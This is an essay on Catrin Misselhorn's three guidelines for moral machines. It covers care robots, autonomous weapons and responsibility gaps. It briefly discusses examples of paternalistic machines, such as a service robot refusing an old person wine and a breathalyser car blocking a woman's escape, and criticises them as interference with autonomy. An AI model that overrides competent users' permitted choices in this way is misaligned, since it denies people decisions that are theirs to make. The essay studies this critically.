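# Catrin Misselhorn's three guidelines for moral machines

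## The three guidelines and the kind of machine they apply to

Machine ethics is the study of whether and how people can build machines that make moral decisions, and of whether they should. Catrin Misselhorn, professor of philosophy at the University of Göttingen since 2019 and before that in Stuttgart, thinks that such machines are possible in a limited sense and that three guidelines should restrict them. The current wording comes from Misselhorn's *Artificial Moral Agents* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on responsible AI:

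- First guideline: "Moral machines should promote human autonomy and not interfere with it."
- Second guideline: "Artificial systems should not make decisions about life and death of humans."
- Third guideline: "It must be ensured that humans always take responsibility in a substantial sense."

"Human autonomy" here means self-determination (*Selbstbestimmung* in Misselhorn's German), a person's ability to live by their own values. A machine is autonomous in the much weaker sense that it runs without direct human control.

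Misselhorn gave nearly the same three principles in February 2019, in *Roboterethik*, a paper for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (a German political foundation), but the third demanded that humans always exercise control as well as take responsibility for what the machines do. The 2022 chapter drops "control" and adds "in a substantial sense". She does not comment on the change, but it looks more like a tightening than a weakening, because she had already argued in 2019 that a supervisor who can stop a machine in principle may be unable to in practice, through failing attention or lack of independent information. The later chapter also names the definition of "meaningful control" as one of the greatest challenges for machine ethics, so the demand for control survives as part of what substantial responsibility would require, though the older wording was easier to check.

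Misselhorn's shorter texts from 2018 express the concerns behind the guidelines but do not yet list the guidelines themselves. Her article in APuZ (2018), a German journal for civic education, ends by leaving open the ethical basis on which artificial systems should make decisions. Her slides for a talk that March, *Programmierte Moral* (2018), include among the risks the moral disempowerment of humans and a break with the practice of holding people responsible, which are recognisably the concerns behind the first and third guidelines. In the introduction to *Grundfragen der Maschinenethik* (2018), her book on the basic questions of machine ethics, she announces verdicts on particular uses. Care comes out best, while autonomous weapons and self-driving vehicles raise fundamental objections. She therefore seems to have generalised the guidelines from cases she had already judged. They can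 be expected to fit those cases well, so any poor fit deserves more attention.

### What counts as a moral machine

Misselhorn builds on the philosopher James Moor's division of ethical agents into four types. An ethical impact agent is anything whose use has good or bad effects, such as a digital watch that reminds its owner of an appointment. An implicit ethical agent has moral values built into its construction. Moor's examples include the alarm that goes off when an aircraft gets too close to the ground. There are also implicit immoral agents, such as a slot machine designed to keep people playing. An explicit ethical agent identifies the morally relevant information in a situation and processes it to reach a decision. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about something) and free will, and so far only humans qualify.

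Misselhorn doubts that watches and alarms should be called agents at all, since anything moral about them comes from their users or designers. Her moral machine is what Moor calls an explicit agent. She calls it a functional moral agent, to distinguish it from humans, who have full moral agency.

Her smallest example is a robot vacuum cleaner that meets a ladybird. It can suck the insect in, drive around it or chase it away. Misselhorn considers this a moral choice because it depends on whether one may kill animals for the sake of cleaning. Ordinary models cannot make this choice, but a prototype based on the Roomba has an ethics module that takes account of insects' lives, with an optional "kill button" for spiders. This makes the prototype, in a very small way, an explicit agent, while the ordinary vacuum cleaner is at most an impact agent.

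In APuZ, Misselhorn gives two conditions for saying that a machine acts rather than merely runs a mechanism, both of them matters of degree. First, an agent must be the source of what it does. For her, this requires only that it interacts with its surroundings, adapts to changes in them and can start an activity without human intervention. Second, it must act for reasons. She adopts a model that goes back to David Hume, in which a reason is a belief coupled with a "pro-attitude" such as a desire: someone goes to the library because she wants a certain book and believes the library has it. A machine needs states that function like beliefs and pro-attitudes. Suppose a system holds patients' self-determination as a value and comes to believe that something is violating it. It will then try to change the situation to restore the value. Its reason is a moral one, which is enough for functional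 moral agency.

This puts her between two positions in the philosophy of mind. Daniel Dennett holds that we may ascribe beliefs and desires to a system whenever doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Misselhorn thinks this makes moral agency too easy to attribute, and that it gives engineers little help because it treats the machine as a black box. Jerry Fodor held that thinking is computation over structured symbols, a kind of inner language, which she finds an extremely demanding standard. She requires inner states that have the right function, but they need not be real thoughts. She can therefore accept John Searle's objection that shuffling symbols by rule never amounts to understanding them, and say that the machine has only "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires".

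A drawback of this view is that a state's function depends partly on the people who describe the system. In *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts* (2022), Misselhorn imagines a chatbot that recognises when someone is in a mental crisis and offers help, and that keeps running after humanity has died out. She concludes that it would no longer be a moral agent, because nobody would be left to interpret the pixels on its display in that way, whereas the last surviving human would still be one. This is slightly at odds with her complaint against Dennett.

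Misselhorn uses chess programs to answer the objection that the vacuum cleaner's programmers make all its decisions. A chess program plays far better than the people who wrote it, who would have no chance against a world champion, so they cannot have told it which move to make in each position. They gave it procedures for finding good moves, and they cannot foresee everything these procedures will produce. This is even more true of AlphaGo Zero, the Google DeepMind program that started with only the rules of Go and learned by playing against itself. Misselhorn calls such a program an agent because it pursues a goal by suitable means, in ways its makers cannot predict or control.

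Misselhorn concedes that the software still fixes every move. Her claim is only about what programmers can know and control. But she argues that if the world is deterministic, the laws of nature fix human behaviour just as completely, and we still regard humans as agents. Indeterminism would only add chance, which is no better for agency.

The reply seems right but incomplete. Unpredictability alone doesn't show that a machine makes decisions, since dice are unpredictable too, but a chess program also has a goal, which dice lack. The harder problem is that chess has a settled definition of winning, while the programmers of a moral machine have to supply some view of what a good outcome is, which is a large part of any moral decision. Misselhorn more or less agrees. In DWIH New York's *An Interview with Dr. Catrin Misselhorn*, she compares functional morality to the conventional stage in Lawrence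 Kohlberg's theory of moral development, because the machine follows programmed standards instead of reaching them through its own deliberation. So the chess argument shows that the machine makes the particular decision, but the people who built it still set the standard behind that decision and plausibly keep some of the responsibility.

### Acting without being responsible

Responsibility takes more than agency. Misselhorn lists four conditions and treats all of them as necessary:

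- Free will: the action rests on the agent's free will.
- Causality: the action would not have come about without the agent's involvement.
- Intention: the agent did it on purpose, or at least accepted the consequences.
- Knowledge: the agent knew the consequences, could have foreseen them, or could have found out with reasonable effort.

In the summary on the front page of the 2019 paper, she denies that machines meet any of the four conditions. Her argument inside is more careful and more plausible. She writes that machines have no free will and that it is problematic to ascribe intention or knowledge to them. She does not deny causality there, and denying it would be odd, since the ladybird would have lived if the vacuum cleaner had not been running. Because responsibility requires all four conditions, the lack of free will is enough to show that machines are not responsible.

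Much therefore depends on free will, and her reply about determinism complicates this. If humans could be responsible even in a world where natural laws fix everything they do, free will must be compatible with such a world, and one could ask why a sufficiently sophisticated machine might not have it too. Her best answer is in APuZ, where she says that free will makes it possible to decide against an option one has recognised as moral. Machines so far lack this ability, and she adds that they ought to lack it, to protect their users. On this reading, machines' lack of responsibility is partly something that designers should preserve. She also sees no need for conscious machines, since they might have moral claims on us, which would complicate putting them to work.

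Misselhorn calls agency without responsibility the central feature of AI systems. It also causes much of the trouble with them, because when a machine cannot be responsible for what it does, there may be no human who is responsible either. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

### From the controversy to the guidelines

Defenders of moral machines often argue that such machines are inevitable. Autonomous technology will end up in moral situations, and humans cannot supervise all of it: there are too few staff, some decisions have to be made too fast, some places are too dangerous, and human intervention is sometimes itself a risk. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Misselhorn accepts this reasoning but makes it conditional. If we want to use autonomous systems in a certain field, we will need moral machines there. We can also decide not to use autonomous systems, so the question is in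 which fields, if any, moral machines are morally right.

Misselhorn's conditional shows that "we" as a society have a choice, but not that the people who bear the risk will get to make it. She herself points out that people walking down a street cannot opt out of other people's self-driving cars, and she complains that politicians are removing legal barriers under what they perceive as economic pressure.

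Judging field by field also helps decide whose morality a machine should follow. Reasonable people disagree about ethics, and John Rawls thought that in free societies they always will. If a device affects only one person, Misselhorn would have it follow that person's values. If a machine affects the vital interests of people who never chose it, she wants generally binding law.

Misselhorn presents the guidelines as lessons from her review of ten disputes about moral machines, not as deductions from a moral theory. The reasoning behind the first guideline is clearest in her discussion of machines designed to prevent immoral use. Suppose a car will not start when it detects alcohol on the driver's breath. A woman has had a few drinks at home when her partner becomes violent, and she runs to the car to escape. The device keeps a drinker off the road but leaves her with her attacker. An override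 button would help her, but it would defeat the device's purpose. Safety is one value among several, and a machine that enforces it without exception takes decisions away from people who may have good reasons to decide otherwise.

The second guideline addresses the fear of leaving killing to machines, both in war and in programming cars for unavoidable crashes. Misselhorn argues that soldiers in war have at most a permission to kill, never a duty. The third guideline responds to the responsibility gap. She also reports a deeper concern, drawn from Kant, which could support a far stricter rule. If morality is a practice among beings who set their own ends and reason with one another, a functional agent cannot take part in it, and one might object to every moral decision that people delegate to a machine, however rare. Misselhorn does not adopt this stricter rule, which would rule out the care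 systems she recommends.

Misselhorn notes in a footnote that the guidelines address only the arguments in this particular controversy. Other principles, such as fairness in a machine's decisions, come from general ethics, so a machine could satisfy all three guidelines and still make unfair decisions.

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, two critics of the whole project, proposed a moratorium on commercialising moral machines that would still allow academic research. Misselhorn finds this at least reasonable as long as the objections lack good answers, but she sees loopholes. A company can sell a car that is a moral agent without marketing it as one, because algorithms are often trade secrets. Technical parameters can also contain moral decisions. For example, engineers may tune a car to put its passengers' safety first, which shifts risk to more vulnerable road users even though no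 one has written down a moral rule.

Hidden parameters are also a problem for the guidelines, because a car that has them may be only an implicit agent on Moor's scheme, and a rule about moral machines would not cover it. The second guideline does, because Misselhorn worded it for "artificial systems" in general. In 2019 she used that broader term in the first guideline too. It is unclear whether she meant anything by narrowing the first guideline, but the older wording was better.

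### General-purpose models

Misselhorn had in mind moral machines that each do one job. In APuZ she wrote that a machine's morality normally extends to one context of use, while human morality can apply to any part of life, and in 2022 she still described the moral reasoning of artificial systems as highly domain-specific. Her *Programmierte Moral* slides list universality first among the marks of full moral agency. Her description of machine morality as domain-specific was fair for an ethics module in a vacuum cleaner, but it does not fit the general-purpose AI models of 2026. The same model will discuss a dying parent's treatment, a tax return and a quarrel between friends, and as an agent it can also act in many such matters. It can give reasons for a moral judgement and revise it when someone objects.

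Universality no longer clearly separates humans from machines. Misselhorn's claim that machines cannot reflect on their values, justify them or change them also looks weaker, although one can doubt, with Searle, whether a model that produces a justification has reflected on anything. In the 2018 article, she argued that machines bear no responsibility because they lack this ability. Her later work relies mainly on free will and intentionality, which a wider range of competence does not supply, so her conclusion still stands, though on fewer grounds.

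The models' values also have a different origin. Developers instil them largely through training, sometimes guided by written principles. Misselhorn wanted to confine purely learned morality to strictly controlled laboratory conditions, because such systems are hard to predict and their decisions are hard to reconstruct. She viewed hybrid systems more favourably, which start from a given framework of values and adapt it by learning, and today's models are arguably closer to those. But they are still hard to predict and their decisions are still hard to reconstruct, which strengthens her chess argument and makes the third guideline harder to satisfy.

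The hardest premise to maintain is probably that one can judge each field separately. This works when a machine is built for one field, as a care robot is. But a general-purpose model acts as a care adviser when an old man asks it about his pills, and as something else a minute later. Regulators can still judge each use separately, but then the guidelines have to apply to what people do with a model, because the model as a product belongs to no particular field. The choice in Misselhorn's conditional also becomes harder to make, since a machine can enter a field simply because people there start asking it questions.

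## Elder-care robots: moral decisions that machines may take

Misselhorn judges elder care more favourably than her other two applications. The number of old people will rise sharply in many countries, and there will not be enough carers for them. A machine that works without constant supervision might let some of them stay in their own homes for longer. She has in mind a domestic system that brings food and medicine, helps its user to sit up or wash, and reacts to falls. In her 2019 paper for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, Misselhorn lists moral decisions that such a system would face and the values that conflict in each:

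- Reminders: how often and how insistently should it remind someone to eat, drink or take medicine? The user's self-determination conflicts with their health.
- Calls for help: if someone has not moved for a while, when should it call relatives or a doctor? Relatives may want to know at once, and the user may not want them to.
- Monitoring: should it watch the user round the clock, and what should happen to the data? Here privacy matters too.

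Most of this is not yet in everyday use. *Robotik in der Pflege* (Fabisch, 2026), a report from the Hochschule Zittau/Görlitz in Germany, describes night-watch robots that patrol care homes, detect falls and alert staff. About 100 social robots made by Navel Robotics are in daily use in German homes. But high costs, unreliability in complex tasks and unsettled safety rules are holding back wider use, and the more ambitious machines remain mostly in research and pilot projects.

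### Whose values should the system follow?

Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, two pioneers of machine ethics, made the most detailed earlier attempt at a moral care system. Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, explains how their system, EthEl, reminds old people to take medicine. A doctor or nurse enters when the medicine is due, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, and how soon that harm would occur. As time passes, EthEl weighs three duties: to respect the patient's self-determination, to avoid harm and to do good. It issues a reminder, or notifies a relative or doctor, once that is better on balance than doing nothing. This already improves on a device that calls the doctor after three refusals, whatever the medicine is.

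To settle conflicts between the duties, the Andersons scored each option from −2 (a strong violation of a duty) to +2 (a strong fulfilment) and relied on ethics experts to say which option was right. The software derived a general rule from four of the 18 possible cases, and the rule also gave the answers the experts considered right in the other 14.

Misselhorn objects that three duties are too few, since dignity, privacy, company and play also matter in care, and she criticises the rule for being the same for every patient. She also doubts that ethics experts have the authority to make binding decisions for other people, because people disagree persistently about morality. Rawls called this disagreement reasonable pluralism and explained it by the "burdens of judgment". These burdens include complex evidence, vague moral concepts, and values that can be realised only at the expense of others.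 People who agree on what matters may also weigh it differently, partly because their life experiences differ.

Misselhorn infers from pluralism that people have a right to make their own moral decisions, particularly where a decision mainly affects them. Pluralism does not make morality a matter of taste, however. In the interview with DWIH New York, she contrasts morality with liking spinach, which there is little point in discussing.

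That inference needs another premise, because disagreement among experts does not show that the patient judges better. One could just as well conclude that everyone should compromise. The missing premise is presumably that the patient has to live with the result, which also explains Misselhorn's rule that users' values govern private devices and public law governs those that affect other people. She is confident that such laws are possible despite pluralism, because most people accept German law on abortion and assisted dying even where it does not match their own views.

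Decisions about a user's care can also affect relatives, such as a daughter who learns of her father's fall a day late. Misselhorn answers that family and friends can usually look after their own wellbeing, so the system need not weigh it. The relatives' worries on her list are then best understood as something the user may care about, and the system should give them as much weight as the user does. Her rule is harder to apply in a care home, where a night-watch robot monitors everyone on the corridor and no single resident's view of privacy can determine what it does. She suggests that having several people to care for might be a reason to give each of them their own system.

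### The moral avatar

Misselhorn wants a system that starts from a fixed list of values and learns how its particular user weighs them. Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, sets out four steps:

1. Researchers interview people who need care and draw up a list of the values that matter to them. They sort these with the help of the capabilities approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, which holds that people are entitled to certain basic abilities, such as being healthy and forming their own idea of a good life.
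2. They write everyday scenarios in which these values conflict, for example whether the system should constantly send medical data to a hospital.
3. Programmers translate the scenarios into algorithms, so that the system can recognise a user's value profile and respond to it.
4. The user trains the system by choosing between options in the scenarios. From the answers it works out which values the user holds and how they rank.

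The system keeps learning after training. The user can tell it that a decision was wrong, and can override it at any time. In the 2024 paper, Misselhorn calls such a system a "moral avatar", a representation or extension of the user's moral character. However, it should ignore some wishes, such as a preference for injuring other people or animals because it would make the user feel better.

People's stated values may also be distorted. An old man who thinks he is useless to society may say that nobody needs to be called if he falls. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, because he has adapted his wishes to bad circumstances. Misselhorn would have ethicists discuss such views with old people in focus groups instead of just recording them, and she thinks a list of capabilities everyone is entitled to also helps. This gives the experts a role again, though only as partners in a discussion.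 The discussion takes place at the first step, however, when researchers draw up the general list. The man who thinks he is useless may train his own system years later without having talked to anyone about it.

### A reminder for two users

The users and weights in this example are invented. Anna and Bernd have each refused an evening tablet, and missing it will do them some harm. The system can accept the refusal or remind them again. The scores are those the Andersons' method gives to a similar choice, in which a nurse either accepts a patient's refusal of an antibiotic or keeps trying to persuade them.

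| Option | Self-determination | Avoiding harm | Doing good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it rest | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Remind again | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Anna cares a great deal about making her own decisions, so her weights are 3, 1 and 1. Not reminding her again scores 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, and reminding her again scores −3 + 1 + 1 = −1, so the system leaves her alone. Bernd worries about his health, and his weights are 1, 2 and 2. Not reminding him again scores 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, and reminding him again scores −1 + 2 + 2 = 3, so the system gives him another reminder.

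Suppose that Anna's tablet is vital. On this scale, not reminding her gets at worst −2 for harm and −2 for the lost benefit, while reminding her gets +2 for each. Not reminding her then scores 6 − 2 − 2 = 2, and reminding her scores −3 + 2 + 2 = 1. The system still does not remind her, even if she will die without the tablet. Perhaps Anna would want that, but she may have answered questions only about ordinary tablets.

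Misselhorn is not committed to this arithmetic, since she gives no formula and doubts that all these values can be expressed as numbers and offset against each other. But an avatar still has to derive a decision from a profile, and any method that extends answers about small matters to grave ones will have the same difficulty.

### What the first guideline rules out

The avatar is Misselhorn's model of how a machine can promote self-determination. She illustrates the interference that the guideline forbids with the Swedish television series *Real Humans*, in which a service robot refuses an old person unhealthy food and drink. A robot that withholds a second glass of wine from a competent adult to protect her health treats her like a child.

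Misselhorn adapts another example from van Wynsberghe and Robbins, in which a car breathalyser keeps a woman from fleeing her violent partner. This is a less clear case than the wine, which harms only the drinker, because a drunk driver may kill somebody else. By Misselhorn's rule, public law should therefore decide whether cars have breathalysers, and a parliament could require them for much the same reason that it sets speed limits. The problem with the breathalyser is that it cannot recognise an emergency in which almost everyone would want an exception. That is a good objection to machines that enforce a rule blindly, but it is not mainly about living by one's own values.

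An override serves the purpose of a care system, which is to do what its user values, but it would defeat the purpose of the breathalyser.

### Who may use an avatar

Misselhorn (2024) concludes that an avatar might protect its user's self-determination better than human carers or relatives, who may be tempted to impose their own moral views. She reports no trial of such an avatar, so this remains a conjecture. Her conditions are that nobody should have to accept care from a machine, that the user must be physically frail but mentally able to make basic decisions about their life, and that the system must not leave people isolated. Isolation is a real danger where carers are the only people an old person still sees. She doubts that automation is the only answer to the shortage of carers and suggests letting more people migrate to do the work.

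Some critics think that self-determination is the wrong ideal for care, because dependence and vulnerability are part of any care relationship. Misselhorn replies that this view can itself be patronising, since it implies that old people who want to be independent have misunderstood what matters. Her reply is persuasive when applied to the people she has in mind, who can speak for themselves.

The condition about mental ability is hard to meet. Many people who need care have dementia, and according to Fabisch's report, care homes now use social robots mainly for them. Someone may also train an avatar at 78 and develop dementia at 83. The system is meant to follow changes in its user's values, but Misselhorn doesn't explain how it could tell a change of mind from a loss of judgement. Another person would have to check from time to time whether the user still meets the condition.

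### When a late call is fatal

Suppose Anna hates false alarms, so her system has learned to wait two hours when she lies still before calling anyone. One afternoon she has a stroke, and the call comes too late. Did the system make a decision about life and death, which the second guideline forbids?

On one view, the robot only carried out Anna's decision. She accepted a risk in return for being left in peace, as many people do when they choose to live alone. This fits the idea of the robot as an avatar, which is supposed to extend the user's character without replacing her judgement.

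Misselhorn cannot easily give this answer, though. She argued that a chess program makes its own moves because its programmers cannot foresee them, and Anna could not foresee everything the system would infer from her answers either. In defending delegation, Misselhorn says that the avatar decides in situations where users cannot do so on their own. Anna is in that situation when she is unconscious on the floor, and she cannot use the override that was supposed to correct the system's mistakes. If the avatar is a moral agent even in the functional sense, it seems to have made the decision to wait.

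The guideline's wording covers much more than decisions to kill or to choose who dies, though Misselhorn could say that it applies only to those. That reading would fit weapons and unavoidable crashes, and it would leave out Anna's case, since the care system did not choose her death. Keeping emergencies out of the learned profile altogether would probably be better. The system would call for help at any sign of a stroke, unless the user had expressly told it not to after hearing that she might die as a result. The decision would then be recognisably hers. People like Anna would have to put up with more false alarms, and the system would still have to judge whether she was asleep or ill, but that is a factual judgment which an ordinary fall alarm also has to make.

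### Moral skill and moral improvement

Delegating moral decisions to machines may do harm even when the machine makes every call on time. Aristotle thought that skill in moral reasoning is part of a good life and that people acquire it through practice. If machines take over moral decisions, people may lose the skill. Misselhorn notes the standard reply that people have plenty of other occasions to practise. She gives a better reply for the avatar, which is that users must exercise their moral capacities to train it. This is one reason she prefers explicit scenarios, though they are cumbersome, to a system that infers its user's values from behaviour. Her other reason is that collecting the behavioural data might itself violate the user's privacy.

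This helps the user but not the nurse or son who used to decide whether to insist on the tablets and now gets less practice at such decisions. Misselhorn's reply to the Kantian worry that morality is a practice among people who can reason with one another has a similar limit. The reply is that the avatar takes no decision that the user would otherwise have taken. That is true when Anna forgets a tablet, but when she refuses one, she is awake and able to argue, and the machine has replaced the person she would have argued with.

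Markus Gabriel, a philosopher at the University of Bonn, is much more hopeful about AI's potential effect on people's morals. In an extract from his book *Ethische Intelligenz* in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, Gabriel (2026) argues that we can and should develop AI systems that improve us morally. In his view, ethics begins when people learn to express their feelings, because only then can they tell which impulses to follow and which to restrain. People express their feelings in language, including feelings they have not noticed, and language models find the patterns. He thinks these models now "know" us better than all psychotherapists put together, and that their relationship advice keeps improving.

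Jelinek writes in *Can AI Scale Ethics?* that Gabriel used to deny that machines think but now holds that they think without being conscious. Jelinek accepts that AI might notice neglected interests or inconsistencies that people miss, but objects that recognising something morally relevant does not give a system the right to decide what should be done.

That objection about lost skill has less force when a machine only talks with people than when it decides for them, because someone who argues with a chatbot about whether to apologise to his sister is practising moral reasoning. Lüber (2026), in *Does the world even exist?*, reports that Gabriel advocates an "ethics with AI", an ongoing conversation between human and machine intelligence. But Gabriel gives no evidence in the extract that such conversations have made anyone better. He also observes that chatbots follow each answer with more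 offers to keep users from leaving, which gives some reason to doubt that the conversation serves the user's interests.

Misselhorn's avatar accepts its user's values, within limits, and acts on them. Gabriel imagines a machine that is always "reflecting, correcting and expanding us". Whether such a machine promotes self-determination or interferes with it depends on whether people can see and reject its corrections. He and Misselhorn disagree most about data. Gabriel's hopes depend on what people reveal without noticing, and he sees no breach of privacy as long as companies anonymise it. A care system cannot use anonymous data in this way because it has to know whose values it is following.

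## Autonomous weapons: the argument that a human must decide to kill

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks its targets without human intervention. Its purpose is to kill, whereas a care system may cause a death by calling for help too late. Simple autonomous weapons already exist. Kunkel (2021), in *Autoregulative Waffensysteme. Automatisierung als friedensethische Herausforderung*, describes the IAI Harpy, a missile that circles over enemy territory until it picks up a particular radio signal, usually from an air-defence system, and then dives onto the source. It cannot easily tell whether the signal comes from a military base, a house or a hospital.

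The roboticist Ronald Arkin wants to give such weapons an ethics module. As Misselhorn describes it in her 2022 essay, the module implements four principles from jus in bello, the moral and legal rules for fighting a war once it has begun:

- Discrimination: attack only legitimate targets, such as combatants and military installations, and never civilians or protected buildings.
- Military necessity: attack legitimate targets only if this promises some military advantage.
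- Humanity: keep unnecessary suffering and incidental harm to a minimum.
- Proportionality: use only means that are in proportion to their purpose.

Arkin also adds a "responsibility advisor". Before a mission, the operators must accept moral responsibility for it by entering their names and duty numbers. One person can stop an attack that the system has selected, but ordering an attack that the module has blocked requires a second person to authorise it.

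Arkin's main claim is that these weapons would make war more humane. He expects them to follow the rules better than soldiers do and so save lives, especially civilian lives. According to Kunkel, Arkin reasons that a machine feels no anger, frustration or fear. It also does not have to shoot from a safe distance to protect itself, so it can let a possible threat come closer and assess it better. The point about distance is a weak argument for autonomy, however, because a remote-controlled machine has nobody inside to protect either.

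Misselhorn accepts just war theory for the sake of argument. She assumes that killing in war can be morally permissible, or at least excusable, and tries to show that leaving the killing to machines would still be wrong. This assumption makes her conclusion more interesting than a pacifist's, since a pacifist would reject all weapons, including Arkin's.

Misselhorn may even be conceding too much by assuming that an army has permission to kill in war. On one disputed view, soldiers have this permission because they are defending themselves. Kunkel points out that this justification becomes very doubtful when one side sends only machines and takes no risk. If that is right, such an army may not have permission to kill.

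### No duty to kill

Misselhorn considers her argument from moral duty the decisive one. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Killing in war is at most permissible. The permission suspends the general ban on killing in a particular situation, but it does not create a duty to kill.
2. People may leave undone what is merely permissible.
3. So someone must decide, in the particular situation, whether to kill, and must take responsibility for that decision.
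4. A machine cannot take responsibility, because it lacks free will and other necessary conditions.
5. So a human must make the decision.

According to Misselhorn, Arkin agrees that an autonomous weapon should kill only where there is a duty to do so, but he believes that such duties exist. On her reading, he holds that a permissible killing becomes a duty when it is also militarily necessary, as an attack on an enemy convoy might be.

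Misselhorn answers that this kind of necessity is not strict. Whether to attack the convoy depends on the chances of success, among other things, and a single convoy is unlikely to decide a war. Arkin himself distinguishes five degrees of necessity, which he weighs against the expected harm to civilians. A duty based on military necessity would then also have to come in degrees, but she thinks duties are strict and unconditional.

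This last step is the weakest part of her reply. A strict duty can begin at a certain point on a scale. For example, a doctor may have a clear duty to operate on a severe case but no duty to operate on a mild one. Many philosophers also follow W. D. Ross in thinking that other considerations can outweigh a duty. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch should break the promise to save a drowning child, even though they had a duty to keep it. The care system EthEl weighs duties against one another in this way. Misselhorn does not discuss duties of this kind in her reply to Arkin.

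She has a better argument in the convoy example itself. Military necessity shows at most that an attack would help to win the war. But armies can usually pursue victory in other ways, and Arkin's four principles don't require them to take every permissible advantage. This objection works even if duties do come in degrees.

### Mercy and the hostage-taker

Misselhorn wants her argument to support two others. One comes from the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who borrows an example from Michael Walzer. A soldier has a naked enemy in his sights. The enemy is a legitimate target but poses no direct threat, and his vulnerability makes him look like a fellow human rather than an enemy. The soldier may decide not to shoot, whereas a machine would kill him without hesitation. In a passage Kunkel quotes, Leveringhaus writes: "Mercy and pity may, in certain circumstances, be the right guide to action."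 He concludes that the human ability to act otherwise has value in itself.

Programmers could tell the machine to spare naked soldiers, and current AI models could probably recognise many other signs of helplessness. Leveringhaus therefore needs to say that it matters whether someone feels mercy, and not just whether the enemy survives. The enemy soldier might care only about surviving. A human who is able to act otherwise can also shoot prisoners in a rage, which is part of Arkin's case for machines.

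Misselhorn raises a different objection, using Leveringhaus's example of a bank robber who has taken a hostage. Leveringhaus does not think it would be right to let the robber get away out of compassion. He treats the case as self-defence extended to another person. Misselhorn doubts that defending someone else is like defending oneself. If someone attacks me, I may choose not to kill him, as long as nobody else is harmed. If I spare the hostage-taker, the hostage may be harmed. There is much more moral pressure to kill him if this is the only way to free the hostage. If killing him were a duty, the ability to refrain would have no value.

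So Leveringhaus's argument works only where there is no duty to kill, and Misselhorn's first premise is supposed to establish that there is never such a duty in war.

But the hostage example also casts doubt on that premise, because soldiers sometimes defend other people too. Suppose a patrol can stop a militia from massacring a village only by opening fire. If there is a duty to kill the bank robber, there is surely one here, and just war theory gives no obvious reason why war would remove it. Misselhorn leaves open whether one may let the robber go, and she does not apply the example to war.

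She could reply that the patrol has a duty to rescue the villagers, and that only a human can judge whether this requires killing. That may well be true, but then her objection is to the machine's poor judgement, which better engineering might fix. A weaker premise, that most killing in war is not a duty, seems safer. It would still count against most uses of autonomous weapons, though not clearly against a machine that guards a village.

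### The responsibility gap

The second argument comes from the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow. In his view, an act of killing in war is permissible only if it complies with jus in bello and somebody bears responsibility for it. As Misselhorn explains, a responsibility gap arises when an autonomous weapon violates the rules of war and three conditions hold:

- Nobody intentionally programmed or manipulated it to do so.
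- Nobody could have foreseen that it would.
- No human had control over it once the operation had started.

In that case no human had the intention, knowledge or control that responsibility requires, and the machine is not responsible either. The ordinary problem in war is that many people share responsibility and each bears only a little, but here no one bears any.

The second condition is harder to meet than it looks. On Misselhorn's account, people can be responsible for consequences they accepted or could have foreseen. A commander who sends out a weapon knowing it is unpredictable can foresee that it may kill the wrong people, even if he cannot foresee which ones. We blame drunk drivers on a similar basis. A responsibility gap therefore arises only when a weapon fails even though people had good reason to trust it. Such cases are possible, but they are rarer than cases in which nobody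 could predict what the machine would do.

Misselhorn thinks her own argument explains why someone has to be responsible at all. If a killing is permissible but not required, it happens only because someone chose it, and that person must answer for the choice. She questions whether responsibility would even be an issue if killing were a duty. That seems wrong, since a police officer who has a duty to shoot is still responsible for whom he shoots.

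Misselhorn's argument also needs support from Sparrow's. The robot vacuum cleaner makes an optional choice when it steers around a ladybird, and she has no objection to that, so the fact that a choice is optional cannot by itself show that a human must make it. Her fourth step has to add that someone must be answerable for killing a human and that a machine cannot be, which is very close to Sparrow's claim. Each of the three arguments therefore seems to need the others, although she describes hers as the deeper foundation for the other two. Her argument adds to Sparrow's the claim that lawful killings need a responsible human too, because nobody had to carry them out.

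### Responsibility at the push of a button

The third guideline demands that humans always take responsibility "in a substantial sense". Arkin could say that his system already satisfies this, since an operator has accepted responsibility and can stop the machine. Whether he is right depends on what the operator can actually do. In her 2019 paper, Misselhorn explains the usual military classification:

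- In-the-loop: a human operates the system and makes all the decisions, possibly by remote control.
- On-the-loop: the system runs by itself, while a human supervises it and can intervene at any time.
- Out-of-the-loop: the system runs by itself and no human can intervene.

Misselhorn doubts that the operator of Arkin's on-the-loop system has real control. People cannot watch a screen attentively for hours and then decide within seconds. Operators also depend on the system for their information, so they may have no independent grounds for doubting it. The system will have passed many quality checks, which gives them a further reason to trust it over their own judgement. It also seems unfair for the operator to bear full responsibility when the programmers wrote the algorithms that largely determine what the system does.

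The points about attention and information are the strongest, because they show that the operator may not meet the conditions for responsibility, whatever he has signed. The complaint about unfairness is weaker, because if the programmers deserve a large share of the blame, then there are people to blame, and the problem is how to divide responsibility between them.

Misselhorn thinks a responsibility gap can arise even when a human is in the loop. For example, an officer who has ninety seconds to approve each target on a list that software has compiled, and who sees only what the software shows him, makes the decisions in name only. Misselhorn therefore supports the call by human rights organisations for meaningful human control, in which a human can understand, judge and stop what the system does. Kunkel reports a similar standard from Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who helped to define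 the term. For them, it is not enough for a human to press a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, without "cognitive clarity or awareness".

### Deciding in advance

A commander might object that he does decide to kill, only earlier. He orders the machines to destroy every tank in a valley between six and eight in the morning, and they find the tanks.

In the 2019 paper, Misselhorn argues that a human must make the decision to kill a particular person. Taken literally, this would also rule out ordinary artillery, since gunners who shell a hillside often don't know who is on it. She does not say how artillery differs from autonomous weapons. One difference is that the gunners know where and roughly when their shells will land, and somebody can look at the hillside first. An autonomous weapon selects its victims after the commander's decision, using information he did not have. The longer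 it searches and the larger the area, the less his decision determines who dies.

That makes the difference a matter of degree. Two hours in an empty valley might be acceptable, but a month in a populated province would not be. Kunkel also considers whether people could use such weapons safely in simple settings, such as the deep sea or a clearly bounded airspace, though she sees open questions about who counts as a combatant there. Misselhorn's guideline allows no such exceptions if the weapon kills people.

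### What if the machines save lives?

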